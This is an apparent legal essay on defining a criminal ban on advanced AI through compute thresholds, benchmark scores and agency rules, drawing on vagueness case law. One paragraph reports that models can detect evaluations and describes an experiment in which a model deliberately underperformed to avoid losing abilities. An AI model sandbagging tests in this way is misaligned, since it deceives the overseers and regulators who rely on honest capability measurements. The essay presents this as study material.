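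Throughout these years an exporter could calculate a machine's rating and compare it with the limit. The auditors objected to the limit's effectiveness, because it no longer kept military computing power from other countries. Like someone linking weaker computers to get around the export limit, an AI developer could try training several models below the compute threshold and merging them. The EU's rule on merged models would cover this, but a statute that doesn't say how to count compute might not. A number written into a criminal statute could also stay out of date longer than the MTOPS limits did, because an agency could raise those limits without waiting for Congress.

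### SB 1047 and "similar or greater performance"

California legislators tried to keep a compute threshold current by tying it to performance. The version of SB 1047, an AI safety bill, that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Developers were to judge this by commonly used benchmarks. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the performance clause was meant to stop efficient new models from escaping the law.

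The clause would have done that job, but developers could no longer have told from their own compute count whether the law applied, which is the main advantage of a numerical threshold. If algorithms kept improving at the nine-month pace, a model trained in 2027 with a sixteenth of the compute could match the 2024 model. The developer would first have to imagine that 2024 model, and few if any public models had used 10^26 operations by the end of 2024. Models trained with equal compute can also perform quite differently because of their data and training methods. Choosing a typical one is much like identifying the ordinary burglary in *Johnson*. The word "similar" also doesn't specify how close the performance must be, just as "serious" in that case didn't specify a level of risk.

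Naming the year helped, because the standard would otherwise have moved every time training methods improved. But if Congress put the same clause in a criminal ban, a vagueness challenge would be much more likely to succeed than one against a threshold of 10^26 operations alone. Even if prosecutors proved the exact number of operations, they would still have to argue about what people should have expected the model to do.

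Critics of SB 1047 worried that the clause would cover small models over time. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes their concern that a small model might have similar general ability and still do worse on every benchmark. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, removed the clause and added a requirement that a model's training compute cost more than $100 million.

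The performance clause in one version would have extended the law to cheaper models as methods improved, while the cost requirement in the other would have exempted more models as computing became cheaper. The cost requirement was also somewhat unclear, because the bill used average cloud prices "as reasonably assessed by the developer", and a company that owns its chips pays no cloud price. Still, an accountant could calculate the cost from published prices.

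Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. A year later, legislators kept the 10^26 threshold in SB 53 but left out the performance clause and the cost requirement. Because the threshold will become outdated, the law lets the state's Department of Technology advise legislators on changing which companies it covers, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

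## Benchmark scores as the legal line

A benchmark score is a number, like a count of operations, but it measures what a model can do instead of how much computing went into it. Congress could make it a crime to develop any model that scores 70 percent or more on a named test. Such a limit would cover a model that reached that score even if it took little computing to train, and jurors would not have to decide which humans to compare it with.

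A drafter might consider HLE-Diamond, a refined version of a very hard academic test, Humanity's Last Exam. It has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. In October 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) ran it on leading models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 68 percent. That is 2 points below the imagined limit of 70 percent, close enough that details of the test could determine whether a model crosses it.

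### What goes into a score of 68 percent

Claude Opus 5.5 got 78 percent of the reasoning questions and 58 percent of the knowledge questions right, which averages to 68 if the two halves count equally. If reasoning counted for 60 percent of the total, the same answers would reach the legal threshold of 70, and the developer would have committed a crime. Nobody can prove that any one weighting is correct, so the statute would have to choose one.

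Under its published methodology, Artificial Analysis also asks the model each HLE-Diamond question once, without tools such as a calculator or a search engine. Another language model decides whether the answer matches the official one. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the grading models for the original Humanity's Last Exam and two other tests, and updated a fourth test at the same time. Most models moved by less than a point on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, but one rose by 2.7. A change of 2.7 points hardly affects a ranking, but it could decide a criminal case about a model 2 points from the limit.

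The version of the test matters even more. In August, Claude Opus 5 led the Intelligence Index with 63. The index's publisher then released a harder version, and in late October the newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. A statute banning models that score 60 or more on "the Intelligence Index" would have covered Claude Opus 5 in August but no model on the October list.

Correcting errors also changes a test. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. If a statute named FrontierMath without specifying a version, a court would have to decide whether Congress meant the test before or after the update.

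The performance clause in California's SB 1047 did not even specify which test to use, referring only to "benchmarks commonly used". Developers use many benchmarks, and a model's ranking can vary between them. In the October results, six models each led at least one of the nine tests in the index.

### The margin of error

Even a complete description of the test leaves some uncertainty about the result. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error is the typical gap between that score and the model's long-run rate on similar questions:

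standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model answers 68 percent of 1,000 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. A 95 percent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 2.9 points, in each direction, from roughly 65.1 to 70.9. A limit of 70 falls inside that interval, so nobody can confidently tell from one run whether the model's long-run rate is above or below the limit. A tester would need about 2,100 questions to narrow the interval to 2 points each way.

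This calculation assumes the 1,000 questions are a sample from a larger supply of similar ones. A statute could instead forbid scoring 70 percent on these particular questions, in which case the score would vary by chance only from run to run. Suppose a model always answers 600 of them correctly, always misses 240, and gets each of the other 160 right half the time. Its average is still 68 percent, but the standard error falls to about 0.6 points, and 70 is well outside the interval. The tester would have to repeat the run to measure this smaller error.

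So the same model could be in doubt under one reading of the law and clearly legal under the other. In *Williams*, Scalia distinguished between a fact that is hard to prove and a law that is unclear about which fact must be proved. A model's long-run rate may be hard to prove, but the reasonable doubt standard protects the developer in that case. If the statute doesn't make clear whether the crime depends on the long-run rate, the average of several runs or one official run, the developer does not know what the law forbids. Congress could settle that in a sentence, for example by banning any model that averages at least 70 percent over five runs on a fixed set of questions.

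### Effort, tools and repeated attempts

A tester can also change a score by doing more to bring out the model's abilities. For example, developers let users choose how much work a model does before it answers. On the October index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost about ten times as much per task. A limit of 50 would cover the model at its highest setting but not at its lowest.

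Early FrontierMath scores differed widely between testers. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of the problems, but Epoch AI measured about 10 percent the following April. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* notes that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version and that the benchmark had changed between the two tests. Scores for the smaller o3-mini at its high setting varied similarly. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a 2025 LessWrong post, reports 20 percent with eight tries and 32 percent with a tool for running Python code. In a comment on the post, someone from Epoch AI gave its own result as 11 percent.

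The number of attempts matters because models are inconsistent. If a model has a 30 percent chance of solving a problem on each try, it has a 94 percent chance of solving it at least once in eight tries. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured inconsistency on tasks that people find easy, grouped into sets of four related prompts. The five best models scored between 96 and 98 percent on single attempts, but between 80.5 and 92.4 percent when they had to succeed on every prompt in a set. A legal limit of 95 percent would therefore ban all five models if it applied to single attempts and none of them if it applied to whole sets.

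A business that wants a dependable assistant would care about the lower figure, but a legislator worried about catastrophe would probably prefer to count the best of several attempts, since a model that can design a weapon even one time in four is dangerous. That choice is sensible, but the law would then have to limit the number of attempts.

A statute could specify the version of the test, the grader, the effort setting, the tools and the number of runs, so that anyone following it should get nearly the same score. The law would then not cover any ability that appears only with better tools. Congress could try to cover those abilities by banning any model "capable of" a score of 70, but a developer would then have to guess how hard some future tester might try.

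### A limit that drivers cannot feel

Developers might object that even a fully specified score gives them no warning, since they cannot sense when a model crosses from 69 to 70 percent. California drivers raised a similar objection to a 1981 state law that made it a crime to drive with 0.10 percent or more of alcohol in the blood. Under the older ban on driving "under the influence", prosecutors had to prove that the driver was impaired. Richard Burg, who tested at 0.23 percent after his arrest, argued that the new law was unconstitutional because nobody can sense the difference between 0.09 and 0.10 percent.

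In *Burg v. Municipal Court* (1983), the California Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument. Justice Stanley Mosk described it as a claim that the law was "void for preciseness". He accepted that drivers probably cannot sense the limit, but due process requires fair notice of what the law forbids and doesn't guarantee that a person will know at every moment whether he is breaking it. Mosk added that Burg's theory would defeat the purpose of the vagueness rule, because it would invalidate the law for using the scientific measurement that keeps police from acting arbitrarily.

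Another complaint about the limit was that only scientists could understand it. A California appeals court had answered this in *People v. Lewis* (1983) by quoting the U.S. Supreme Court's remark that even trained lawyers may need reference books to know what some statutes forbid. A long testing protocol would therefore not be vague merely because ordinary people would need an engineer to explain it.

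*Burg* is the best precedent for a fixed score, but part of Mosk's reasoning is harder to apply to AI. He wrote that anyone who has drunk enough to approach the limit has already had a warning. The state also gave drivers a free handbook with a chart for estimating their blood alcohol from the number of drinks. A developer knows it is training a powerful model, but it has no comparable chart and cannot know the final score until training ends. It can test unfinished versions, which gives it some warning if the score rises gradually.

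Blood alcohol also exists whether or not anyone measures it. Mosk noted that the statute banned driving at 0.10 percent, not getting that result on a later test, so a driver could argue that the machine was wrong. A model has no HLE-Diamond score apart from the test. The questions and the procedure define what 70 percent means, so an omission from the procedure leaves a gap in the definition of the crime.

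California lawmakers later tied their alcohol limit more closely to the test itself. Breath machines used a standard ratio to convert breath alcohol to blood alcohol, but the true ratio varies from person to person. The legislature rewrote the law to add a limit for breath alcohol. In *People v. Bransford* (1994), drivers sought to prove that their own ratios differed from the standard one, and the California Supreme Court held that the difference no longer mattered. Congress could similarly ban any model that reaches a set score under a stated procedure, regardless of how well the score measures intelligence. A court would probably find such a ban clear enough, though none has yet considered one.

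### The wrist-flick test

New York's ban on gravity knives shows what can happen when a crime depends on what a tester can make an object do. The state prohibited any knife whose blade comes out by gravity or centrifugal force and then locks in place. Police tested a knife by holding it in one hand and flicking the wrist. In 2009 an artist named John Copeland asked two officers whether the folding knife he had just bought was legal. Neither officer could flick it open, and they told him it was legal. A year later another officer opened it on the first try and arrested him.

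Copeland sued, along with an art dealer and a shop called Native Leather. They argued that a failed flick didn't prove a knife was legal, because someone stronger or more practiced might be able to open it. The shop's owner had given the district attorney more than 300 knives that she guessed might be illegal. His office kept every knife that opened at least once in ten attempts.

The Second Circuit rejected the vagueness challenge in *Copeland v. Vance* (2018). The judges held that legislators may define a weapon by how it works and need not provide a test that proves a knife legal. They thought the law rested on an objective fact, whether the knife flicks open and locks. The shop had made no real effort to test its stock before the investigation, and it had no evidence that any of the seized knives opened inconsistently. But the court wrote that an ordinary person would not have enough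 notice that the law covered a knife that flicked open only once in twenty attempts. It thought a conviction might also be invalid if only someone with highly unusual abilities could flick the knife open.

A benchmark law that did not limit the number of tests would raise the same problem. A knife that opens on one flick in ten has about a 65 percent chance of opening at least once in ten attempts. A model that answers 68 percent of questions correctly in the long run has about a 9 percent chance of reaching a 70 percent limit on a test of 1,000 new questions. If prosecutors could run ten such tests and use the best result, that chance would rise to about 62 percent. The outcome would depend on how many tests they ran, even though the model's ability stayed the same.

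A model's score also depends on the tester's skill. Copeland's knife had apparently loosened with use, whereas the numbers in a finished model stay the same, but testers keep finding better ways to question it. A developer might try in good faith to reach 70 percent and fail, then learn two years later that someone else had succeeded with a new method. If the law covered whatever score the model was "capable of", the developer's failure would not prove the model legal, just as the two officers' failed flicks had not proved Copeland's knife legal.

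A court might be able to narrow a phrase like "capable of". In *United States v. Powell* (1975), the Supreme Court considered a ban on mailing guns "capable of being concealed on the person". It read "person" to mean an average person dressed in a way that helped hide the gun. A federal judge could similarly read "capable of" a given score to mean that a competent tester can reach it with ordinary tools. That would exclude scores that only an exceptionally skilled tester could reach, but lawyers would still argue about which tools were ordinary.

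#### Cracco's knife

Joseph Cracco, a sous chef, brought a narrower case over the folding knife he used at work. Police had arrested him in Grand Central Terminal, and he said the officer needed four or five flicks to open the knife. The officer denied it. A prosecutor indicated that she would consult a supervisor about dropping a case in which the knife took five attempts to open, but maintained that the office could prosecute one.

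In *Cracco v. Vance* (2019), Judge Paul Crotty held that New York's gravity knife law was unconstitutionally vague as applied to Cracco, because neither the statute nor the prosecutors had set how many attempts to flick a knife open were allowed. He accepted Cracco's proposal that a knife must open on the first or second flick to support a charge. This limit gave owners a clearer rule, but a judge had to supply a number that the legislature had left out.

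The ruling no longer has legal force. New York repealed the ban while the district attorney was appealing, so the Second Circuit vacated the judgment as moot in *Cracco v. Vance* (2020). A developer's lawyer could still borrow Crotty's reasoning, but *Copeland*, which contains the passage about one flick in twenty, still stands.

Both cases involved a law that punished people who did not know their knives would flick open. The Legal Aid Society, which opposed the law, described a client sentenced to two and a half to five years over a utility knife from Home Depot. In *Copeland*, the judges had "no doubt" that a mental state requirement would have fixed many of the challengers' complaints. The recklessness requirement in the Sanders-Casar bill would help a developer whose own careful tests had come out well below the limit. It would help less if the developer knew that better testing methods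 usually appear within a year or two.

### Leaked questions and worn-out tests

A benchmark also becomes less useful as models learn its questions. Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include a public test and its answers. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested for this effect in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Models read a description of a software bug and had to name the file that contained it without seeing the code. They were right up to 76 percent of the time on projects included in the benchmark, but no more than 53 percent on projects outside it. The difference suggests that they remembered some of the answers.

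OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 as a more reliable version of an older test. About 18 months later, in February 2026, it said the benchmark was no longer useful, because some of the problems had appeared in models' training data and many of the checks it audited rejected correct solutions. If Congress had written a score limit on the benchmark into a criminal statute, the limit would still be clear, and prosecutors could still bring charges over a model that had only memorized the answers.

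Keeping the questions secret would slow this process. Artificial Analysis now bases 60 percent of its index on tests with private questions or withheld answers, though HLE-Diamond is not among them. But if a score defines a crime, secret questions prevent a developer from checking its own model before the government does. One remedy is to publish a sample, as the company did for another of its tests, adjusting the public set so that models score about the same on it as on the private set. If Congress required a matching sample, developers would have something like the drinking chart in the California handbook, and secrecy would probably not make the law too vague.

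It also matters who can see the secret test questions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the benchmark's questions and could see the problems and solutions for all but 50. That arrangement might be acceptable for research, but under a criminal law it would give one potential defendant access to test material that its competitors lacked.

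Secrecy does not stop a model from recognizing that it is taking a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1, while people scored 0.92. A model that recognizes a test could deliberately do badly. In an experiment that Apollo Research published in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got far fewer arithmetic problems right after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. A legal limit would create a similar incentive if models learned about it in training.

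A deliberately low score makes a law easier to evade, but not vaguer. If the law bans scoring 70 percent or more under a fixed procedure, a model that deliberately scores 50 is legal, however capable it is. If the law bans being capable of 70 percent, a prosecutor could train the model further to recover the hidden ability, which would bring back the dispute over how much effort a tester may use.

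### Replacing the test

Since benchmarks become less useful over time, there is a good case for letting the legal line change. In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. Her proposal concerns safety duties for leading developers, who can adjust their paperwork when the definition changes, but a developer facing prison needs to know the line before starting work.

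Changing the test can move the legal line even if the pass mark stays the same. CritPt v2, a test in the October index, has 70 research-level physics problems. Artificial Analysis uses only 40 of them, because seven leading models had solved the other 30 in all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 needs 19 of the remaining 40 to reach 70 percent overall. To keep the same standard on the shorter test, a legislator would have to lower the pass mark from 70 to 47.5 percent. Leaving it at 70 percent would legalize models that were banned under the full test.

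Testing organizations often handle such changes by giving the same people both versions and working out which scores correspond. Congress could require the same for models, with the conversion published before a new version took effect. The conversion would have a margin of error, so a developer close to the old limit might not know whether its model complied until the new figures came out.

The EU's AI Act uses a moving standard, defining "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. In a criminal law, such a standard would make a developer's guilt depend partly on its competitors. When the leading model improved, a model just behind it could become legal without changing. Comparisons with the leader also depend on the test. The best model released for anyone to download trailed the leader by 26 points on the October version of the Artificial Analysis index, but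 by only 18 on FrontierCode 2.0, one of the index's nine tests.

It would be safer to keep each version of the test in force for a stated period and apply a new version only to training that begins after its publication. A ban on possession would also need a rule for older models. Without one, a new test could make a lawful model illegal even though the model hadn't changed, much as the passage of time changed the legal status of amniocentesis in *Lifchez*. Congress could exempt models that had passed the old version, or give owners time to retest them and delete any that failed. An exemption would give owners the clearest notice, but it would also keep any dangerous model that the old test had missed legal.

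## Standards set by an agency

Congress could let an agency choose a number or test. The statute would state the crime in general terms, the agency would publish the exact number or test, and anyone who broke the agency's rule would commit the crime. The final version of California's SB 1047 worked partly this way. As *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains, a state agency would have set the bill's compute threshold from 2027 onward, and the original 10^26 would have stayed in force if the agency had not set a new one by then.

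An agency can hire specialists and revise a rule more easily than Congress can amend a law. But it can give worse notice than a statute if it keeps its decisions secret or makes them too late.

### Crimes that depend on a regulation

The Supreme Court held that Congress can make it a crime to break an agency's rules in *United States v. Grimaud* (1911). Prosecutors had charged two men with grazing sheep in a California forest reserve without a permit. The statute did not mention grazing permits. It directed the Secretary of Agriculture to make rules protecting the reserves and made breaking those rules a crime. The Court held that Congress had created the crime and fixed the penalty itself, and that the Secretary had only filled in the details.

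The law in *Touby v. United States* (1991) is closer to a ban on a new technology. Underground chemists could invent drugs faster than the government could ban them through its usual procedure. Congress therefore let the attorney general ban a drug temporarily if necessary to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". He had to consider three factors, among them the risk to public health, and publish a notice at least 30 days before the ban began. The ban lasted a year, and he could extend it by six months.

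A jury convicted Daniel and Lyrissa Touby over Euphoria, a stimulant under a temporary ban. They argued that the official in charge of prosecutions should not also decide what is a crime. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, reasoning that the Constitution divides power between the branches of government, not within the executive branch. The Toubys' objection would be even weaker against the Department of Artificial Intelligence that Sanders and Casar propose, because the Justice Department would bring the prosecutions.

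### How much Congress may leave open

When Congress delegates power, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Van Arsdale and Frazier wrote in *Defining “Frontier AI”* (2023) that this test was lenient in practice but that some commentators expected the Supreme Court to strengthen it.

The Court came close to tightening the limits on what Congress can delegate in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). Congress had let the attorney general specify how a new registration law applied to sex offenders convicted before it passed, and an offender who failed to register faced up to ten years in prison. Justice Kagan, writing for four justices, upheld the law by reading it to require the registration of earlier offenders as soon as feasible. Justice Alito supplied the fifth vote but said he would reconsider the Court's whole approach to delegation if a majority were willing. Justice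 Gorsuch, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas, dissented and objected to letting the country's chief prosecutor write his own criminal code.

Six years later, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), six justices kept the lenient test and upheld the charges that phone companies pay to subsidize service for rural and poor customers. Kagan wrote that Congress must make clear the general policy an agency should pursue and the boundaries of its authority. Roberts joined her this time, and Alito dissented with Gorsuch and Thomas.

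That case concerned money, and the Court has never settled whether Congress must be more specific when breaking a rule can mean prison. In *Touby*, the justices acknowledged that their earlier cases were unclear on this, but they did not have to decide it because the drug law was specific enough under either standard. As an appeals court judge, Gorsuch argued for a stricter rule in *United States v. Nichols* (2015). He drew three conditions from *Touby*: the statute should set a clear general rule, make that rule depend on a factual finding by the executive, and list the criteria for that finding.

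A ban on superintelligence could satisfy all three. Congress could forbid training a system above a published line without permission. It could direct the department to set that line where the evidence shows a serious risk that people would lose control of a system, and name the evidence to consider, such as tests of whether a system can hack or copy itself. It could also limit the department's discretion, for instance by setting a minimum compute threshold of 10^25 operations. Such a law would probably survive under *Consumers' Research* and might even win Gorsuch's vote. A bare instruction to "prohibit superintelligence" would be much riskier. Congress would also have to grant the power expressly, since judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute and expect clear authority for rules of great importance.

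Two bills would leave the final decision on changing their definitions to Congress. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a replacement for the 10^26 threshold in the definition of advanced AI, but Congress would have to approve it, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have required the commerce secretary to recommend changes to its definition at least every two years. If Congress enacts each change itself, it avoids the objection that it delegated too much power, but the definition can change only as quickly as Congress can pass a law.

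### A number, a list or an individual finding

An agency could define which systems are banned by publishing a numerical threshold, listing forbidden systems by name, or judging each system separately. Export control provides the best evidence of how these methods work at trial, because exporters who willfully break the licensing rules have faced up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in the Sanders-Casar bill.

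The leading example is the First Circuit's *United States v. Zhen Zhou Wu* (2013). Zhen Zhou Wu and Yufeng Wei ran a company that bought electronic parts in the United States and shipped them to China. It had never applied for an export license. Some of the parts were signal converters, and the Commerce Department's published list covered converters rated to work from −55 to 125 degrees Celsius, a range better suited to military equipment than to home electronics. Anyone could compare the manufacturer's ordering information with the list. The trial judge wrongly told jurors not to question the department's classification of the parts, but the appeals court upheld the convictions for exporting the converters because nobody disputed the ratings.

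A published compute threshold or benchmark score could work the same way. If the agency borrowed a private benchmark, it would have to specify the version, because a federal regulation cannot update automatically when an outside standard changes, as Van Arsdale and Frazier explain. Congress can adopt future versions in advance, as it did when it defined "drug" partly by reference to a privately published manual, the United States Pharmacopoeia. For a criminal ban, specifying the version is safer. The agency would also have to make the final decision itself. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court let the FCC use a private company's calculations because the commission remained in charge.

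A list of names gives even clearer notice. In *United States v. Hammoud* (2004), the Fourth Circuit held that jurors in a terrorism case had to accept the government's earlier decision to list Hezbollah as a terrorist organization. The Supreme Court later vacated the judgment on other grounds. But such a list is easy to evade. Judge Frank Easterbrook explained in *United States v. Pulungan* (2009), a case about riflescopes, that listing every controlled weapon would be futile because manufacturers change their model names and a Mark 5 may replace the Mark 4.

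More basically, officials cannot list an AI model that nobody has trained. They can ban a drug before anyone sells it because a diagram of the molecule identifies it completely. No such diagram exists for a future model. A list could therefore support a ban on possessing, copying or modifying existing models, but the agency would need another method to stop developers from creating new ones.

A finding about an individual system is the most flexible method because officials can consider everything they know about that system. The European Commission can already designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it took fewer than 10^25 operations to train. Whether such a finding can support a criminal conviction depends largely on when it was made.

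### Findings made after the fact

Wu and Wei had also exported phase shifters, microchips used in both military and civilian equipment. Prosecutors said the chips were on the State Department's munitions list, which describes categories of items instead of naming products. The relevant category covered parts "specifically designed or modified" for listed military electronics, except parts "in normal commercial use".

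The First Circuit held that the category was not too vague as applied to Wu and Wei. Jurors knew to consider what the chips were designed for, what equipment they worked with, and whether they had normal commercial uses. Wu had promoted himself as an expert in export rules, and suppliers had warned the company in writing that the chips might need a license. The law also punished only willful violations.

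The warnings seem to have mattered a great deal to that holding, because the government had disagreed about the chips. The Commerce Department classified them in 2002 as ordinary dual-use goods, but the next year a Defense Department committee told the manufacturer privately that they belonged under the State Department's rules. An exporter who had found only the Commerce classification could have made a much stronger argument that it lacked notice.

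The State Department ruled on the first chip in December 2007, 18 months after Wu and Wei shipped it. It never formally ruled on the second chip but certified to the trial court that it was covered. The trial judge told jurors not to question either decision. The First Circuit vacated both convictions on these counts because officials may not decide after an export that it was illegal and take that question away from the jury.

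In *Pulungan*, a man tried to send 100 Leupold riflescopes to Indonesia. The munitions list covered scopes "manufactured to military specifications". He argued in the trial court, the Western District of Wisconsin, that an ordinary person could not tell whether this meant only scopes made for the military or also scopes sold to the public that met the same specifications. The State Department had decided that his model was covered but had not published the decision, and prosecutors argued that courts could not review it.

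Easterbrook rejected that argument for the Seventh Circuit. He compared officials' keeping a designation "in a desk drawer" until a criminal trial to the methods of totalitarian governments. The court reversed the conviction because prosecutors had not proved that the defendant knew the scopes met military specifications. The law firm Crowell (2009) wrote that the decision may have "opened the door a crack" to court review of unpublished rulings.

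Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March, and in September the new department finds that the model is superintelligent. Under *Wu*, prosecutors would have to prove to the jury that the model met the legal definition in force in March, and the September finding alone would not be enough. The jury would therefore still have to decide what "exceeds human cognitive performance" means. The finding would help prosecutors only with later conduct, such as keeping the model after the department ordered the developer to delete it.

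*Wu* offers developers only limited protection, however. The court upheld the conspiracy convictions, reasoning that people can conspire to export controlled goods even if the goods turn out not to be controlled. A company that believed its planned model was prohibited and agreed to train it anyway could face a similar charge.

### Asking before training

An exporter who is unsure whether the munitions list covers an item can ask the State Department for a ruling, called a commodity jurisdiction determination, before risking prison by exporting it. The First Circuit counted this procedure against Wu and Wei, following the remark in *Hoffman Estates* about businesses that can clarify a rule by asking.

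A similar procedure for a planned training run would need a deadline. The State Department's regulations have let an exporter request faster handling after 45 days but have not guaranteed an answer by then. If chips rent for $2 an hour, a developer renting ten thousand of them would spend $480,000 a day, or $21.6 million over 45 idle days. The law would also have to specify what happens if the department misses the deadline. Automatic approval would be dangerous under a law meant to prevent a catastrophe. Automatic refusal would be safer and just as clear, but officials could then block a project by doing nothing, so the developer would need a way to challenge the delay in court.

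The answer must also protect the developer from prosecution. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids companies to bribe foreign officials, is a useful model. A company can describe a planned transaction to the Justice Department, which has 30 days to give its opinion. If the opinion is favorable, courts presume that the transaction was legal unless prosecutors prove otherwise. The act also exempts the company's documents from public records requests.

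A training plan is harder to judge than a business deal because the finished model may be able to do more than anyone expected. The department could approve the plan up to stated checkpoints, such as the first time an unfinished version copies itself to another computer without help. A developer that followed the plan would be safe from prosecution until it reached a checkpoint, when it would have to stop and report. Without checkpoints, an approval would either protect a developer that had accidentally built something dangerous or fail to protect one that had done everything the department asked.

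Confidentiality matters because a detailed plan would show competitors how to build the model and might help someone build a banned one. But secret answers help only the companies that receive them. At the time of *Wu*, the State Department did not officially publish its rulings, so exporters could not learn from rulings issued to others. The Internal Revenue Service handles a similar problem by publishing its answers to taxpayers with identifying details removed. An AI department could publish the size of an approved run and the reasons for approving it, but leave out the company's name and training methods.

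### When an agency changes its position

When an agency can revise a standard, one risk is that it will apply the new version to past conduct. For years, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did not punish broadcasters for an isolated, fleeting swearword. In 2004 it decided that even one could be indecent, and it applied the new policy to programs that Fox and ABC had already aired. ABC and its affiliates faced fines of about $1.24 million for roughly seven seconds of nudity in a police drama.

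In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the penalties because the broadcasters had no fair notice of the FCC's new policy when the programs aired. The FCC had not fined Fox and had promised not to hold the old broadcasts against it, but the Court would not make fair notice depend on an agency's promise. The Court did not decide whether the new policy was too vague. An agency may still change its rules for the future.

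People who relied on an agency's old position have some protection even if the agency had misread the law. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), a company accused of polluting a river said it had relied on Army regulations that treated the statute as covering only waste that obstructed navigation. The Supreme Court held that the company should have had a chance to prove its reliance at trial.

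Training runs complicate the distinction between past and future conduct because they can last for months. A developer might start a run when the limit is 10^26 operations and have completed 6 × 10^25 when the department lowers the limit to 5 × 10^25. The developer has then already exceeded the new limit and cannot undo the extra operations. As with a new version of a benchmark, the department could apply the new limit only to runs that begin after the change. If it thought a run already underway was too dangerous to finish, it could order the developer to stop by a stated date, and prosecutors could charge the developer for continuing past that date but not for the earlier work.

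### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The federal government has already restricted individual AI models by letter. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter, issued under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, ordering it to cut off foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Cody, 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Froman, *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after the company agreed to more safeguards.

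Anthropic would have had little basis to call this order vague, because it named the models and the people who could not use them. Other developers knew that two models had crossed some line, but the letter did not give them a general standard for their own models. Cody adds that comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. If officials enforced a criminal ban through letters like this, each recipient would have clear notice once its letter arrived, but a rival with a similar model could only guess whether it was next. The Supreme Court described this danger of arbitrary enforcement in *Kolender*.

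An agency can reduce this danger by issuing a general rule soon after it sends a letter. In August 2022, the Commerce Department told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell its most advanced AI chips to China. In October, the department published performance thresholds that applied to every chip exporter.

The Trump administration has taken the opposite approach with its broader framework for reviewing new AI models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says officials reportedly finished the framework in early August 2026 but declined to make it public, and that it is voluntary in name only. Conner's October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, says it is still unknown which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Officials can negotiate with companies under an unpublished framework, but *Pulungan*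 suggests they could not use one to define a crime.

### Does delegation only move the vague words?

A skeptic could object that an official told to ban "superintelligence" has the same trouble interpreting the word as a jury does. On this view, delegation just moves the vague words from the criminal statute to the official's instructions.

Two wartime price laws show why it can matter that an agency sets the standard. In *Cohen Grocery*, the Supreme Court struck down a First World War ban on "unjust or unreasonable" prices. During the Second World War, Congress told a price administrator to set maximum prices that were "generally fair and equitable", which is about as vague. But the administrator published actual prices, so sellers had to obey those rather than work out what was fair. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Court upheld the convictions of people who had sold beef above the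 published maximum. They had little basis for claiming that they did not know the price, so their main argument was that Congress had delegated too much power.

The same is true of *Touby*. The phrase "imminent hazard to the public safety" would make a poor definition of a crime, but drug makers did not have to interpret it. They only had to check whether the attorney general had banned their drug.

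The official who sets the line still has a lot of freedom and could set it badly, but he has to set it in advance, in public and for everybody. Companies can comment on a proposed rule and ask a court to review the final one. The police officer in *Kolender*, by contrast, decided separately about each person he stopped, after the person had already acted.

The objection succeeds if the agency merely repeats the statute. A regulation banning "systems that exceed human performance in most domains" would give a developer no more notice than the Sanders-Casar bill does. The objection also succeeds against findings made after the fact, when the developer could consult only the vague statutory words before acting.

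### The department that Sanders and Casar propose

Roll Call reports that the proposed department would write rules for AI development with advice from a new scientific board. According to the sponsors' September 3 summary, the department would also monitor advanced systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. These powers could make much of the bill easier to defend, because once the rules specify how to count operations and what to file, it is fairly easy to tell whether a company trained a model above 10^25 operations without a charter or released one without approval.

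The permanent ban on superintelligence, by contrast, relies on a definition in the statute, and neither Stan nor Roll Call describes a power for the department to replace that definition with a measurable threshold. Without such a threshold, a developer could obtain a charter, follow its approved plan and still face prosecution, with a jury deciding whether its model exceeded human performance in most domains. The approval would be good evidence that the developer had not been reckless, but it would not clarify the definition.

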